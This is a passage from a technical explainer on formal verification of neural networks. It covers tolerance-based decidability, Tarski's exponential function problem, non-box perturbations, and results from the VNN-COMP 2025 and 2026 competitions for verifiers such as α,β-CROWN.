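No algorithm can decide every case if it knows the network's real-valued weights only through approximations. Suppose the network always outputs a single weight w, and the algorithm must decide whether that output is positive. If w is 0, each approximation only shows that w lies in some small interval around 0, so the algorithm can never rule out that w is positive.

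The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance δ > 0. The program must then give one of two answers:

- "certified", which guarantees that N(x) > t everywhere, or
- "possible counterexample", which guarantees that N(x) ≤ t + δ for some x.

If the minimum output over the box is above t but at most t + δ, then "every output is above t" and "some output is at most t + δ" are both true, and the program may give either answer. This freedom makes the problem solvable, and logicians call such problems δ-decidable. The program cuts the box until every piece has output bounds at most δ apart. If all lower bounds are above t, it answers "certified". Otherwise some piece has a lower bound of at most t, so every output on that piece is at most t + δ, and the program gives the second answer.

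For |3x − 1| and δ = 0.01, a piece of width h gives bounds at most 3h apart, so pieces of width 1/512 are enough. The program then reports a possible counterexample near 1/3. It never certifies a false property, but it may reject a true one whose margin is at most δ.

Zero margins also occur in competitions. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With no tolerance, NNV, a verifier that can use a probabilistic method on large networks, came first on a set of 200 image problems, with 190 certified and no penalty. With the tolerance, 19 of these certificates counted as wrong answers and its score for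 the set fell to 0.

A tolerance can also make contradictory answers both correct, because one tool may prove the original property while another refutes the relaxed one. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition adopted a compromise in 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly, but its output may miss the required condition by up to 10⁻⁴. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns full points but can't be used to show that another tool's certificate is wrong. Within the tolerance, the competition therefore accepts both answers, much as the δ-tolerant problem does.

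### Sigmoid, tanh and an open problem in logic

For networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, exact certification raises a question that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. An algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can still do this if the statements may also use the exponential function, and nobody knows.

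Tarski's exponential function problem is whether an algorithm can decide every first-order statement about the real numbers with exponentiation. Such an algorithm would exactly verify sigmoid networks, because y = σ(x) can be written as y·(eˣ + 1) = eˣ. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves the converse, that an algorithm that exactly verifies all networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU (a logarithmic activation function) would solve Tarski's problem.

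The converse may seem surprising, because a network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, while Tarski's statements can multiply variables. Logarithms close this gap by turning products into sums. NLReLU is τ(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), so τ(x − 1) = ln x for x ≥ 1. For numbers x, y and z that are at least 1, the equation

τ(x − 1) + τ(y − 1) = τ(z − 1)

holds exactly when z = xy. A verifier that can tell whether a network's output is exactly 0 can therefore reason about products.

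The theorem applies to the family of activation functions as a whole, so it doesn't show that networks with only sigmoid neurons are as hard as Tarski's problem. However, a solution to that problem would cover these networks too.

The difficulty again comes from exact equality. The network

N(x) = 2σ(x) − 1 − tanh(x/2)

outputs 0 for every x. At x = 1, both 2σ(x) − 1 and tanh(x/2) are about 0.4621172, and computing more digits only shows that any difference must be smaller still. Here a known identity proves that the two are equal. An exact verifier would have to recognise every such coincidence, whether or not anyone has found an identity for it. This is where Schanuel's conjecture, mentioned earlier, comes in.

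Allowing a tolerance removes the logical obstacle, but the problem remains computationally hard in the worst case. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that the tolerant problem is NP-complete for Lipschitz activation functions, including ReLU and sigmoid. In their formulation, the exact problem is to decide whether the output reaches 0, and the tolerant problem is to decide whether it reaches −ε. Taken literally, the tolerant version only moves the borderline case from 0 to −ε. To guarantee that a program finishes, we must accept either answer when the maximum output lies between the two values.

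| Network | Exact yes or no | Answer with a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, rational weights | Possible, NP-complete | Possible, NP-complete |
| Sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, rational weights | Open | Possible, NP-complete |
| Weights known only through approximations | Impossible in general | Possible |

### Changes that do not form a box

A box suits changes measured in the maximum norm. For Euclidean changes, we can enclose the ball in a box, but the box is much larger. If a neuron adds up 784 pixels and the change has Euclidean length at most 0.1, the sum can change by at most 0.1·√784 = 2.8, but the enclosing box allows a change of 78.4. A verifier can avoid this loss of precision in the first layer by using the dual norm of the weights, and then continue with boxes. Zhou and colleagues' framework covers all ℓₚ norms similarly, by measuring slopes in the dual norm.

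The framework of Zhou and colleagues doesn't cover the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another. Moving a white dot one pixel to the right on a black background is a small change in this distance but the largest possible change in the maximum norm. A box that contains both images also contains an image with no dot and one with two dots. Zhou and colleagues mention the Wasserstein distance as an alternative without giving a certificate for it, and regard the choice of an adequate metric as an open problem.

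For ReLU networks, the problem stays in NP under the Wasserstein distance. If we count distance in horizontal and vertical steps, we can describe a change to an image by how much brightness flows in each direction between neighbouring pixels. The changed image depends linearly on these flows, and the limit on the total flow is a linear inequality, so Sälzer and Lange's theorem applies. But a 28-by-28 image has 3,024 such flows, compared with 784 pixels.

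Semantic changes to an image, such as those caused by a moving camera, usually have few degrees of freedom but affect many pixels. The MetaRoom problems in VNN-COMP involve a camera moving by about 0.01 millimetres or turning by about 0.00025 degrees. The verifier receives a box containing the range of each pixel during the movement. This box has 5,376 dimensions, although the camera moves in only one. In 2025, two verifiers each solved 99 of the 100 problems, certifying 94 of them. These certificates are valid for the camera movement, but a counterexample from the box may be an image that no camera position produces.

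Another approach is to put a second network in front of the classifier. In the distribution-shift problems, a generative network takes a digit and a few numbers describing a slant, and outputs the slanted digit. The verifier analyses both networks together over a box of slant values. Three tools solved all 72 problems in 2025, certifying 65 of them. Such a certificate covers the images the generative network produces, which may differ from real slanted digits.

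A small change to text has no natural definition. Each safeNLP problem starts with a sentence and several rewordings, and a language model turns each version into 30 numbers. The verifier must show that a small classifier assigns the same class to every point in the smallest box containing the resulting points. α,β-CROWN, the winner in both 2025 and 2026, decided all 1,080 problems in 2025, certifying 433 and refuting 647. Neither result establishes how the classifier treats rewordings in general, because a counterexample need not correspond to any sentence and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

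### Comparing several runs

Some properties compare the outputs for two inputs. For example, a network that estimates the size of a database query's result should be monotone, meaning that a larger input gives a larger output. We can write the two runs as one network with twice as many inputs. Isac and colleagues prove that checking any combination of linear conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not" reduces to checking whether a single output reaches a threshold. In theory, comparisons are therefore no harder to certify than other properties.

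Interval bounds lose the relation between two runs of a network. Let N(x) = ReLU(x), and let the two inputs be x in [0, 1] and x + d, with d in [0, 0.1]. The second output exceeds the first by between 0 and 0.1. Bounding the runs separately gives [0, 1.1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1.1], which includes negative values and so doesn't prove that N is monotone. Tools that track the difference between the runs, such as TwoSafe, avoid this loss.

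Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express properties that involve several runs of one network or compare different networks. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express both. Two sets of 50 problems each, built on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, exist only in the new version.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network applies the same layers at every step of a sequence. For a fixed number of steps, we can copy the layers once per step to get a feedforward network, so the results above still apply. But the overestimates build up from step to step, and no finite number of copies covers sequences of every length. In 2025, several verifiers in VNN-COMP supported recurrent networks, but the organisers' overview of the problems lists no recurrent networks. The times given earlier for Mamba networks show how long the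 bounds can take to compute.

For systems that run indefinitely, one can instead prove a property of a single step. The cersyve problems concern a controller and the system it controls. The verifier has to show that if the current state is in a safe set, the next state is too. By induction, a system that starts in the set stays safe forever. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, certifying six and refuting six. However, the states have only two to six dimensions, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

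Transformers are hard to certify because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and uses exponentials to compute weights. Exact verification would therefore raise Tarski's problem again, and the dependency problem loosens approximate bounds. The competition's vision transformers are much simplified, with two or three layers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and a simpler operation in place of the usual normalisation. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In 2025, the best tool certified 125 of 200 images for changes of up to 1/255, with a time limit of 100 seconds. The 200 exclude images with known counterexamples and those that a simple method could certify.

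### What branch-and-bound verifiers achieve

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers are converging on branch and bound with linear bounds, run on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN searches for the best slopes α by gradient ascent, then splits on ambiguous neurons, processing many cases at once.

Each case is valid only on one side of the neuron's kink, and a box cannot represent a tilted boundary. The parameter β solves this problem. Suppose the lead in one case is 0.5 + x, the case applies only for x ≥ 0, and the box is [−1, 1]. The minimum over the whole box is −0.5, which is too low to prove that the lead is positive. But for any β ≥ 0, subtracting βx never raises the lead where x ≥ 0. The minimum of 0.5 + x − βx over the box is therefore a valid lower bound for this case, and β = 1 gives 0.5. With one input we could cut the box at x = 0 instead, but the method with β works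 for a kink in any direction.

α,β-CROWN also uses inequalities that link several neurons, and passes smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT uses a method from programs that solve logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records the reason so that the search can avoid the same conflict later.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved the following shares of the problems:

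| Problems | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collisions) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
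| VGG16 (large images) | 138 million | 150,000 | at most 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first analysed them, some properties took days to check, and the checks on others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved every problem within about two minutes.

The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. The largest network in the table was not hard to certify, partly because some of its problems change only a single pixel. The number of ambiguous neurons matters more, and it depends on how a network computes its function. If a neuron is always on and has the value z, we can replace it with c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z). The output stays the same, but for a suitable constant c both new neurons are ambiguous. The Relusplitter problems use the same idea to make neurons with a fixed state ambiguous. In 2025,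 α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of these problems, and the next best tool solved 35.0%.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many instances are easier. One set of 100 problems encodes random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as in Sälzer and Lange's proof. In 2025, three verifiers solved all of them, while the weakest solved fewer than 20.

Across the 16 sets in the main track that year, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. This figure is high partly because 1,080 of the problems concern the tiny safeNLP networks. All 124 unsolved problems involve image classifiers. The figure is also not the share of ordinary images that a verifier can certify, because the easy cases were removed from several sets.

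Time limits affect conclusions about the networks as well. On the six certification-trained image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided at the 1,000-second limit. For the two CIFAR-10 networks mentioned at the beginning, both at radius 2/255, the outcomes were:

| Network | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
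| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust.
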